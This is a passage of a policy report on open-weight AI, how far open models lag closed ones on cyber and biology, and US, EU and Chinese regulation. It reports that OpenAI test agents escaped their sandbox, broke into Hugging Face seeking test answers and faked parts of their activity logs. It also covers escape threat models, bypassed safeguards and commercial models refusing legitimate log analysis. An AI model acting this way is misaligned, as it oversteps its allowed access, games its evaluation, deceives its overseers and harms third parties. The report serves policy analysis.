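Some writers go further and argue that restricting open models could make the world less safe. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, starts from the shortage of computing power outside a few countries. Only 39 countries host public cloud data centres, and only 30 of those have AI chips. Most other countries must either download a model or send their data to a foreign company. Gomes expects that if governments restrict downloads without offering a supervised alternative, people will turn to informal channels and less regulated foreign suppliers, where nobody can monitor them.

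Gomes's evidence for this displacement is chip smuggling and a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69 per cent of whom knew or suspected that employees were using AI tools their organisations had banned. The survey shows that office workers ignore inconvenient rules, but it provides little evidence about whether someone who wanted to make a pathogen could find a substitute for a model its developer had withheld.

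Gomes proposes controls built into chips as well as defence. An international body with a role like that of the International Atomic Energy Agency would oversee the controls, and the chips would record training runs above some level of computing power. Like the computing thresholds in other proposals, this would miss the retraining that removes a model's safeguards, which needs little computing power.

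Open models can also help defenders directly. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. Hugging Face's staff wanted to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the agents, but the commercial models they tried refused because the records contained real attack commands. They completed the analysis on their own machines with GLM 5.2, an open-weight Chinese model. Commey (2026) recounts the case in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* and notes that suppliers could instead give identified emergency teams special access without publishing the models.

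### When withholding a model helps

Withholding an AI model delays only the people who cannot get something similar elsewhere. Commey formalises this point mathematically, using three groups of users. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, may be able to steal the weights or use a rival foreign model. Defenders, such as maintainers of widely used software, often have neither option. Opportunists misuse a model only if doing so is easy.

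If the developer withholds the weights, adversaries and defenders each find a substitute after a random time. A group that finds one at a rate of *λ* per year waits 1/*λ* years on average. Commey's starting values are 0.95 for adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, which give average waits of about 1.05 and 1.43 years. A discount rate, *ρ*, makes early access count for more than late access. Each group's expected access, in discounted years, is then

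*A* = *λ* / (*ρ*(*λ* + *ρ*))

With *ρ* at 0.35, this comes to 2.09 for adversaries and 1.90 for defenders. *A* rises with *λ*, so withholding gives adversaries the advantage whenever they find substitutes faster than defenders do.

Publication gives everyone the model at once, and it adds most for those who would otherwise have had no substitute. After a year of withholding, the chance that a group still has no substitute is *e* to the power −*λ*, which is 39 per cent for adversaries and 50 per cent for defenders. Publication therefore helps defenders more than adversaries if the model is equally useful to both. But opportunists would hardly ever have found a substitute, so they gain almost the full benefit.

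A developer can also give selected defenders the model first and publish it later. This achieves its purpose only if they put protections in place before the adversaries find a substitute and before publication. If they do so at a rate of *μ* per year, and the head start lasts *τ* years, the chance of success is

*P* = *μ*/(*μ* + *λ*) × (1 − exp(−(*μ* + *λ*)*τ*))

where *λ* is the adversaries' rate and exp(*x*) means *e* to the power *x*. With Commey's starting value of 2.5 for *μ*, a one-year head start works about 70 per cent of the time. With slow defenders (*μ* = 0.5) and fast adversaries (*λ* = 4), it works 11 per cent of the time, and making it longer barely helps.

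Commey compares four policies over 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Publishing with safeguards is best in 44 per cent of them, giving defenders a head start in 31 per cent, permanent control in 18 per cent and publishing with minimal safeguards in 7 per cent. Publishing with safeguards does well because even removable safeguards deter opportunists. Commey chose the inputs for illustration rather than measuring them, so these shares are not probabilities. Permanent control is best in 8 per cent of cases when the assumptions vary over a narrow range and in 32 per cent when they vary over a wide one.

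Delaying release helps most when easy access would cause much misuse and sophisticated adversaries are slow to find substitutes. It does harm when those adversaries already have an equivalent AI model and the delay mainly deprives defenders. The calculation includes catastrophe only as a fixed loss from irreversible release, and the analyst has to supply its value. If that loss is large enough, release is worse than delay no matter how fast adversaries find substitutes. The calculation is therefore more useful for ordinary cybercrime than for pandemics.

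### Defence against cyberattack

Most cyber defence consists of finding flaws in software, fixing them and getting everyone to install the fixes. AI helps both attackers and defenders find flaws faster. Richard Horne, head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said in a speech in November 2026 that the maintainers of Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, had fixed over a thousand flaws in its core in one month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). In July 2026 the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearing house that checks flaws found with AI and passes them to the people who can fix them. It has not yet published figures on how many fixes have resulted.

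OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes the present as a "defender's window", a short period in which AI could favour defenders if they get the best models first. OpenAI has an interest in this view because it sells such models, though the number of recent fixes supports it. But defenders cannot use AI in the same way as attackers, according to NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically*. An attacker's program can fail a thousand times with little consequence, while a single bad change by a defender's program may shut down the system it is protecting.

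The best evidence for resilience comes from real attacks seen by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). On 24 November it reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, and partly blamed cheap open models. But Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* that none of the weaknesses the attackers exploited were new. According to CyberScoop, the agency said good security practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it had seen.

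This finding is encouraging, but many organisations have neglected good practice for decades, and AI does not give them the money or staff to catch up. The agency also cannot count unnoticed attacks, which probably include the most skilful ones. It soon became more worried. On 1 December the NCSC announced that two AI models had solved the hardest test built by the UK's AI Security Institute, a simulated network with no deliberately planted flaws. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* summarises the agency's new advice, which is to connect fewer systems to the internet and install fixes within hours.

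An emergency in October had already shown how little time defenders may get. PHP is a programming language that an estimated 70 per cent of websites use. On 21 October its maintainers released urgent fixes for two critical flaws, which researchers had reported after searching the code with OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web. Word of the flaws had leaked early, and many people feared that attackers using AI would exploit them before sites were fixed. The BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation were among those that temporarily limited access to their sites, TechTarget reported. By 26 October attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable, but SC Media UK found no reports of mass attacks.

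Defenders seem to have won that race, and AI helped them by finding the flaws first. They also depended on well-staffed organisations that could react within a day, which a small clinic with an old website and no technical staff could not have done.

### Defence against engineered disease

Biological defence can begin before an attack. Companies that make DNA to order can compare each request with a database of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. Koonin regards this screening as a model for narrow international agreements, because few people have a legitimate need for the sequences and there is a chokepoint. But Koonin warns that AI is weakening screening, since AI tools can help design new sequences that the databases do not contain. Screening can also leak because it works only if nearly all suppliers do it.

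If prevention fails, the damage depends on how early doctors or laboratories notice the outbreak and how fast they respond. Some cities already test sewage for known viruses, and broader genetic testing could detect unknown ones. Moderna settled the design of its Covid-19 vaccine within days of the virus's genome becoming public in January 2020, but testing and manufacturing it took most of the year. In 2021 the G7 governments backed a goal of having vaccines ready within 100 days of identifying a new threat.

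Even 100 days is a long time in an epidemic. If infections keep doubling every week, they grow about 20,000-fold in 100 days, so an outbreak noticed at 100 cases would reach two million. Noticing it four weeks earlier would cut that number by a factor of sixteen. Masks, clean indoor air and isolation can slow the spread in the meantime, and they work even if no one knows which pathogen is coming or which AI model helped make it.

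### Where one success is enough

Resilience works best against harms that a society can survive and learn from. Suppose defences stop 99 per cent of attempts. A thousand attempts at online fraud then produce ten successes, which banks can absorb. But a hundred attempts to release a pathogen that could kill millions have a 63 per cent chance of producing at least one success, if the attempts are independent. To cut that chance to 1 per cent, the defences would have to stop 99.99 per cent of attempts.

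Nobody knows how many AI-enabled terrorist attacks will be attempted, if any. Leading developers and government institutes now treat a major one as a credible concern, according to *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center. Controls that leak are still worth keeping, because every would-be attacker they stop is one fewer for the defences to catch. If each attempt has an independent 1 per cent chance of success, cutting the number of attempts from a hundred to ten lowers the chance that at least one succeeds from 63 per cent to about 10 per cent.

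### Systems that escape control

The resilience argument is weaker still when the danger is a system that escapes its developer. Its premise is that dangerous models will spread whatever governments do, but a model can escape before its developer releases it. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were mainly running on a research model that OpenAI had never released. An unreleased model may be more capable than anything the defenders have. If it could also copy itself to other machines and interfere with attempts to remove it, people might not get the chance to recover and learn.

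Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, reject the assumption that an escape must end in catastrophe. They propose working out what an escaped system could do, with cyberattack the most urgent case, and building defences against each specific harm. They point out that the agents in recent incidents were far from causing serious damage and bad at hiding what they had done, so the public learned of the problem early. That is a fair reading of the incidents so far, but it is less reassuring about later systems that are better at hiding their actions.

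Kapoor and Narayanan also think known methods of controlling AI agents would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, and they admit they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They now want the law to hold developers liable for what their agents do, and they want standards for how AI companies organise their safety work. So even these leading advocates of resilience rely, for this danger, on governments that can make developers obey.

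## How many people can obtain dangerous AI, and how soon

A few governments or companies can contain a dangerous capability only while few developers have it. Chip controls and peer inspection depend on that condition, whereas advocates of resilience assume that many developers will soon have the capability. The evidence comes mostly from measurements of the diffusion lag, the time between a capability first appearing in a closed model and first appearing in an open-weight one. Most estimates for 2026 fall between two and seven months.

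### How researchers compute a lag

The simplest way to measure how far open models lag behind closed ones is to take an open model's score on an index of ability and find when a closed model first reached it. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) does this with a general index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. The model scored about the same as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, released 64 days earlier. By 3 December the lag had grown from 64 to 93 days because nobody had published a better open model.

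A lag measured this way grows by one day every day, then drops when a better open model appears. If an open model arrives 60 days behind and remains the best open model for 100 days, it is 160 days behind by the end and 110 days behind on average. Lags measured on release day therefore understate how far behind open models usually are.

Epoch AI instead averaged the lag over time. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open model then available and found the latest date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. Because scores are uncertain, it recalculated them many times from random resamples of the test results, and counted an open model as level with an older closed one if the open model scored higher in at least 5 per cent of the resamples. The average lag was four months. That rule favours open models, and the average rose to six months when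 Epoch AI required the open model's main score to be strictly higher.

### Lags on cyber tasks

A model's general ability only loosely indicates how dangerous it is, so the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests hacking directly. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, is AISI's first public comparison. It includes 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a cipher. The easiest suit a technically trained novice, and the hardest usually need more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai published in June, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier.

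The other part uses simulated computer networks. On one called "The Last Ones", a model must complete 32 steps in sequence across about 20 machines, which AISI thinks would take a human expert 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence than the short tasks, because there are fewer networks and a model may stall from poor planning rather than poor hacking. Together the tests gave a lag of four to seven months. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

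Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that open-weight models were six to seven months behind closed models on cyber capabilities (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). The best open model by then, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, scored 160. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had scored 157 in March and its GPT-5.5 had scored 162 in April (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch AI's estimate is closer to AISI's than it seems, because AISI counts up to the open model's release, whereas Epoch AI counted up to October, about seven weeks after Z.ai had planned to publish the weights. Without those weeks, Epoch AI would have put the gap at around five months.

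It is less clear whether open models are catching up. The lag AISI measured in cyber capabilities shrank, but the lag Epoch AI measured in general capabilities grew slightly, from an average of three months between January 2023 and October 2025 to four months in early 2026. The measured trend also depends on the test. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that each benchmark is useful only for models from a particular period, so it is a mistake to compare several years of models on one fixed set. For instance, once nearly every model passes an old test, the gap on that test disappears even if the best models are still pulling ahead.

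### Why the true gap is probably larger

Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, plausibly because their developers tune them more aggressively to the public ones. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reports a similar gap. On a public set of programming problems, GLM-5.2 scored 75 per cent and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 87 per cent. On CAISI's unpublished test of rewriting programs in another language, they scored 42 and 61 per cent. Z.ai had described GLM-5.2's coding ability as between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but it scored well below the older Opus 4.6 on a software test written by CAISI.

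Unreleased models add to the gap. Suppose a company uses a new model internally for three months before releasing it, and an open model matches it four months after that. The measured lag is four months, but the company had the capability seven months before everyone else. The extra three months help governments prepare only if the company tells them what it has built, and that time would be lost if somebody stole the weights.

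### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026, shortly before the company was due to publish the weights. One test, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser, and the model has to build the most powerful attack it can for each. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent, compared with 24 for GLM-5.2 and an average of 76 for the leading American models. The American models also achieved the most serious outcome, running arbitrary code on the target, for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, while Kimi K3 never did.

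On "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two strongest American models completed it in six and seven.

Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The testers had switched off the outer safeguards on the American models, which ordinary customers cannot do, so the results compare the models' capabilities. An attacker with an ordinary account may find a weaker model that complies more useful than a stronger one that refuses.

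When Moonshot published Kimi K3, the model was only 95 days behind on Raschka's general index, so it lagged much further on hacking than on most other things. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation, which is training one model on the outputs of another, may explain this. A White House adviser had accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a model trained on Fable's answers would have seen few examples of hacking. The explanation fits the results, but the accusation is unproven, and Moonshot may instead have put less effort into cyber skills.

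Z.ai's next model closed much of the gap within weeks. In August the company said GLM-5.3 was so good at finding and exploiting flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks of safety work (Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026)). *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) then compared it to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted five months earlier because of its hacking ability. Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of the paper's simulated tests, but never got past Claude models' safeguards.

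Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but other testers also rated GLM-5.3 highly. CAISI judged it the most cyber-capable open model so far. On Epoch AI's cyber index, it scored five points below Mythos Preview, though the leading closed models had by then reached 171. Epoch AI's researchers also gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to the browser's users. The model used these fixes to work out how to attack six versions of Firefox, for about $1,000 each (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*).

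In June, the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) urged organisations to prepare for AI-assisted attacks. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) took this to mean that the agencies no longer expected to keep powerful hacking tools out of the wrong hands. Kimi K3's results suggest that this view was premature in June but close to the truth by September.

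### What an attack costs to run

AISI estimates that a 100-million-token attempt at "The Last Ones" costs about $85 with either Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, compared with $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, both Chinese open models. AISI also compared pairs of models on short tasks that both always solved. GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task against $15.17 for Opus 4.6, and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost 28 cents against $12.50 for Opus 4.5. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, so someone running the open models on other machines might pay more or less.

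Low prices partly make up for low reliability. Suppose each attempt at an attack has an independent 10 per cent chance of success, an estimate based on Kimi K3's one success in ten attempts. Then 22 attempts would have a 90 per cent chance of producing at least one success, and would cost about $1,000 at GLM-5.2's price. However, a real company's staff might notice the failed attempts, whereas AISI's network has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

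Attackers need only a model that is good enough for their target, not the best one available. In late September and early October 2026, someone broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. According to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. AISI had found DeepSeek V4-Pro weaker than GLM-5.2 on both kinds of test.

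### Who publishes the strongest open models

Most of the strongest open models come from China. Lambert (2026) writes in *GLM-5.2 is the step change for open agents* that Moonshot and Z.ai had the best reputations among open developers by June 2026. On Raschka's index, the best American open model in early December was Amazon's Ergo, which was 177 days behind the closed frontier, while Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind.

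Publishing weights is a good way to win customers from a richer rival. A business can run an open model on its own computers, keep its data private and adapt the model to its needs, and no supplier can later change or withdraw it. Chinese government policy also encourages publication. In a joint report on Chinese models, the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party point out that China's State Council has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". They add that state investment funds and subsidised computing power help developers sustain heavy losses.

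The chairmen regard all this as a plan to make other countries dependent on China. They have political reasons to take that view, but some of the commercial evidence supports it. New licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, so models that were cheap to adopt may become more expensive. The chairmen also mention reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. If it did, the lag would lengthen quickly, because the many people who can use open models depend on a handful of companies to publish new ones near the frontier.

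### American companies that use Chinese models

The House investigation examined Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that these companies used Chinese open models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory. The committees found that American businesses choose these models because they are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the leading American ones.

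The chairmen compare the models to equipment from the Chinese company Huawei, which American telephone carriers bought for years before Congress set up a $5 billion programme to remove it. A model is harder to trace than a radio mast because a company can download it once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products. The committees concluded that much of the models' use is hard to track.

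If Congress struggles to find out which models large American companies are using, a government is unlikely to find every private copy of a model. Wide commercial use also creates opposition to strict controls, because thousands of businesses would have to replace software that works.

### Evidence on biological capability

The evidence on biology is much thinner. When CAISI asked GLM-5.2 sensitive biology questions, it answered more of them, and in more detail, than the American models did, but fewer than other Chinese models did. CAISI scored whether the model complied and how much relevant detail it gave, but did not check whether the answers were correct, so the test measures safeguards rather than capability.

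The safety organisation SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 was a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking tasks and none of the biology tasks that had both peaceful and harmful uses, while Opus 4.7 refused so many cyber tasks that SaferAI could not finish the cyber part of its evaluation. Success on such tasks does not show that a novice could make a pathogen, which takes laboratory skill, materials and patience as well as information.

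An open model's general ability is indirect evidence of its biological ability. CAISI judged the open model GLM-5.2 similar in overall ability to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025. If their biological abilities are also similar, open models have probably reached the level at which OpenAI and Anthropic added extra biological safeguards in 2025. They may not be similar, because a developer can leave dangerous biology out of the training data without lowering a model's general scores much. A better test would be to give novices an open model and measure how far they get with harmless laboratory work that requires the same skills as dangerous work.

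### Training, adapting and running a model

The number of people who can obtain dangerous AI depends on what they have to do themselves. The table gives rough orders of magnitude because nobody has counted these people.

| What the actor does | What it takes | Who could do it |
|---|---|---|
| Trains a frontier model | Tens of thousands of advanced chips and a large expert staff | About 5 to 10 companies |
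| Adapts an open model | A few thousand dollars or more, and some skill in machine learning | Hundreds of thousands of people |
| Runs an open model | An account with a hosting company, or a good computer for smaller models | Tens of millions of people |

The first number will grow if followers can keep training models with less computation than leaders use. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10²⁴ calculations to train Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, about a tenth of its more speculative estimate for GPT-5. At the rate per chip used earlier, training Kimi K2.5 would take 1,700 H100s running for 100 days. Dozens of companies and governments could buy that many, although few have the staff to use them as effectively. The House chairmen also say that federal investigations found Chinese developers harvesting the outputs of American models through fraudulent accounts. If followers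 depend on such copying, they would need more computation to train a similar model without a leader to copy.

Some ways of adapting a model are much harder than others. The chairmen estimated that removing GLM-5.3's safeguards would cost a few thousand dollars in computing power. Only one person has to do this, because that person can publish the altered version for others to use. Teaching a model a dangerous speciality is harder, since it requires suitable data and someone who knows the subject well enough to check the answers.

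Running a model takes little skill, and most of the world's tens of millions of programmers could do it. One hosting company, Fireworks, processes over 40 trillion tokens a day, according to Cloutier and colleagues. That would be enough for 400,000 attempts at AISI's simulated attack, although nearly all the real use is harmless. A hosting company can watch for misuse, which nobody can do when a model runs at home. The largest open models are too big for home computers, but Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports an August 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year. If that also holds for hacking, something like Mythos Preview could run on a home computer by about April 2027.

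Few people who can run a dangerous model would want to cause a disaster with it. If Bostrom's figure of one in a million is right, about 30 out of 30 million capable users would want to. Others might cause a disaster by accident or for money, and some people with a motive would lack other things they needed to carry it out.

### How much restraint is enough

An illustration with invented numbers shows how the risk depends on the number of unrestrained actors. Suppose 1,000 of them each have a 0.1 per cent chance of causing a disaster in a given year. If their chances are independent, the probability of at least one disaster is

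1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

where *q* is each actor's chance and *n* is the number of actors. With *q* at 0.001 and *n* at 1,000, this comes to 63 per cent. Restraining 90 per cent of the actors leaves 100 and lowers the risk to about 10 per cent. Leaving only ten unrestrained lowers it to about 1 per cent, which still adds up to 39 per cent over fifty years.

Independence is a poor assumption here, because many actors would receive the same new model on the same day. Suppose instead that nine years in ten are completely safe, and in the tenth a newly published model gives every actor a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster. Each actor's average risk is still 0.1 per cent a year, but the totals change:

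| Unrestrained actors | Yearly risk if independent | Average yearly risk if all the danger falls in one year in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 63% | 10% |
| 100 | 10% | 6% |
| 10 | 1% | 1% |

When the danger is concentrated in one bad year, restraining 90 per cent of the actors removes less than half of the risk, because the remaining 100 still have a 63 per cent chance of causing at least one disaster that year. Stopping the publication of the one model that creates this danger would reduce the risk more than restraining 90 per cent of its users.

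The calculation also treats all actors as equally dangerous, but governments usually restrain the careful ones first. If 900 of the 1,000 are law-abiding companies with a 0.01 per cent yearly chance each, and the other 100 are hidden groups with a 0.91 per cent chance each, the average is still 0.1 per cent. Restraining all 900 companies would lower the total yearly risk only from 63 to 60 per cent.

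### Results that would favour each position

The case for controlling AI through chips would be stronger if the most dangerous abilities kept requiring the largest training runs. The lag on cyber and biological tests should then lengthen to a year or more. The cyber results of 2026 show little sign of this, although the supplier states might still delay each new capability by some months.

Private standards would look stronger if the few companies that publish leading open models agreed to outside tests and withheld models that failed. Z.ai's two-week delay was a small step in that direction, but the resulting safeguards were easy to bypass.

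National laws would be the most promising approach if investigators traced most serious misuse to people who rented computers or had accounts with hosting companies, because ordinary police can find them. If most culprits ran their models at home, the laws would still deter some but catch fewer.

If open models stayed only a few months behind frontier models, that would favour relying on resilience, provided that defenders used those months to fix their systems and that attacks with open models mostly failed against the fixed systems. Proof that an open model could guide a novice to a pandemic pathogen would count heavily against relying on resilience, because one success might be enough to cause a pandemic.

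The case for a global sovereign would be strongest if that danger were real and came mainly from people in a few countries whose governments refused to act. It would be weaker if hidden groups evaded even the best national police forces.

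## Whether governments restrain the developers they host

Most leading AI developers work in the United States or China, so any plan that works through states depends above all on those two governments. The European Union hosts few of them, but its detailed AI law applies to foreign companies that sell there. By December 2026 all three had rules for advanced models. Only China required approval before a public launch, and its officials mainly checked the content of chatbots' answers, not whether a model could help someone make a weapon.

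The United States had no comprehensive federal law on AI, as the San Francisco news site Mission Local notes. The table instead shows California's SB 53, because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters in the state.

| | California (SB 53) | European Union (AI Act) | China (generative AI rules) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers that train a model with over 10²⁶ calculations; most duties apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue | Anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the EU market; extra duties above 10²⁵ calculations | Companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China |
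| Duties before release | Publish a report on the model | Document the model; for the largest, test it and reduce serious risks | Pass a security assessment and register |
| Who inspects | Nobody; a state office receives reports | The European Commission's AI Office | The Cyberspace Administration and its provincial offices |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; removal from the market | Suspension of the service, and fines under other laws |
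| Use so far | No known fine | Power to fine began in August 2026 | Regular removal of unregistered services |
| Open weights | Publication counts as release | Exempt from some paperwork, unless the model poses systemic risk | Publication alone is not clearly covered |

### California's law and the Hugging Face hack

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Ziosi (2026) explains in *Trust but Verify* that the idea behind it is for AI companies to design their own precautions and publish the evidence, because they have most of the expertise, and for government bodies to check their claims.

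California's SB 53 requires each large developer to publish a framework for recognising and reducing catastrophic risks. The law defines these as foreseeable risks that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, because a model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without human supervision, or escapes control. The state can fine a developer for breaking its own framework, but no official has the power to stop a release. The law's text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, also lets the developer choose the thresholds, so a company could comply by writing a lax framework and keeping to it.

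The law's first serious test came in July 2026, when AI agents at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI had switched off its models' safety filters to measure how well they could hack. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the models got onto the internet by finding a previously unknown flaw in the one service that connected their test environment to it. They attacked Hugging Face because they reasoned that it might hold the test answers. According to Mission Local, about 700 agents joined the attack, and the agents faked parts of their own activity logs.

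California's SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director there, told legislators in August that the hack "did not meet the threshold". Stolen weights or a loss of control count only if someone is hurt or killed, and a cyberattack counts only if it does damage on a catastrophic scale. The public learned of OpenAI's part in the hack because OpenAI chose to disclose it.

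The state could have read its law more aggressively. The law also counts it as an incident when a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. It exempts tests "designed to elicit this behavior", and KQED takes that to cover OpenAI's test. But OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking, not deception of its own staff, and faking logs looks like deception. The argument might still have failed in court, because the state would also have had to show the higher risk of catastrophe. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has since announced an investigation into the hack.

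Late in the process, legislators limited some types of reportable incident to those causing actual harm and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening to lobbying by technology companies. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required yearly outside audits and a means of shutting models down, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, believes SB 1047 would have covered the hack.

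It is also hard to tell whether developers obey the weaker law. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said in August that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying".

### New York, and federal opposition to state laws

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It uses California's thresholds for size and revenue but gives developers 72 hours instead of 15 days to report an incident. Fines rise to $3 million for repeat violations. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, lists the same four types of critical incident as in California, so a hack like the one in July might go unreported there too. But New York could fix this more easily because the act creates an office that can issue regulations and add reporting duties without new legislation.

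Illinois has passed a similar law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California has also added a system of state-recognised auditors, which WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) compares to those in Connecticut and Virginia. California's system resembles Ball's proposal for licensed private regulators.

An executive order of December 2025 directed federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that get in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard" (DWT, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). Congress could also override California's SB 53 and replace it with a weaker law or with nothing, so SB 53 is a poor guarantee for a foreign government negotiating with Washington.

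### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, signed a one-page accord on AI. The companies promised strong internal controls, an outside auditor to check them, and a board committee to read the auditor's reports, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The accord also says it may make sense to turn these steps into law over time.

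The September text had no dates. In December the companies agreed to set up internal safety teams, hire auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards in place and "aim to" hold a meeting of the board committee. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

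A company could meet all these deadlines and still release a dangerous model, because it sets its own standards and the auditor cannot delay anything. The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) notes that the accord states no consequences for a company that ignores it. Trump called the accord "morally binding". The president could find other ways to punish a company that broke its word, such as cancelling federal contracts, but he could also overlook the breach.

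Federal testing before release is voluntary too. Under an executive order of June 2026, developers can give the government up to 30 days of early access to their most capable models, mainly so that security agencies can judge how well the models can hack. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* notes that CAISI, the federal centre that tested GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, knows most about evaluating models but cannot block one, and that the security agencies, which have more authority, know less about testing AI. The benchmark for deciding which models the order covers is secret. *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), published by the advocacy group ARI, asks the White House to publish its review framework so that Congress can use it in drafting a law.

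### The Federal Trade Commission's investigation

The most forceful federal action on AI safety so far relies on a 1914 law that lets the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) act against unfair or deceptive business practices in almost any industry. In October 2026, the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an investigation that began that summer. According to CBS News in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026), the agency reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, Axios reported.

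Unlike California's emergency office, the FTC can make a company hand over internal records. It could accuse a developer of deception for claiming to test its models more thoroughly than it did. SB 53 helps with this because it makes companies publish safety frameworks, and the FTC can hold them to the promises they make there. The agency would find it harder to act against a developer that was reckless but honest about it. It would have to show that the conduct was unfair, meaning that it caused or was likely to cause substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that the benefits did not outweigh.

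The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first offence of this kind. It obtains an order and can seek fines if the company breaks it. Facebook accepted such an order on privacy in 2012, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating it, about 9 per cent of its previous year's revenue. Any AI developer would take a fine on that scale seriously, but Facebook's came seven years after the order.

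### The European AI Act

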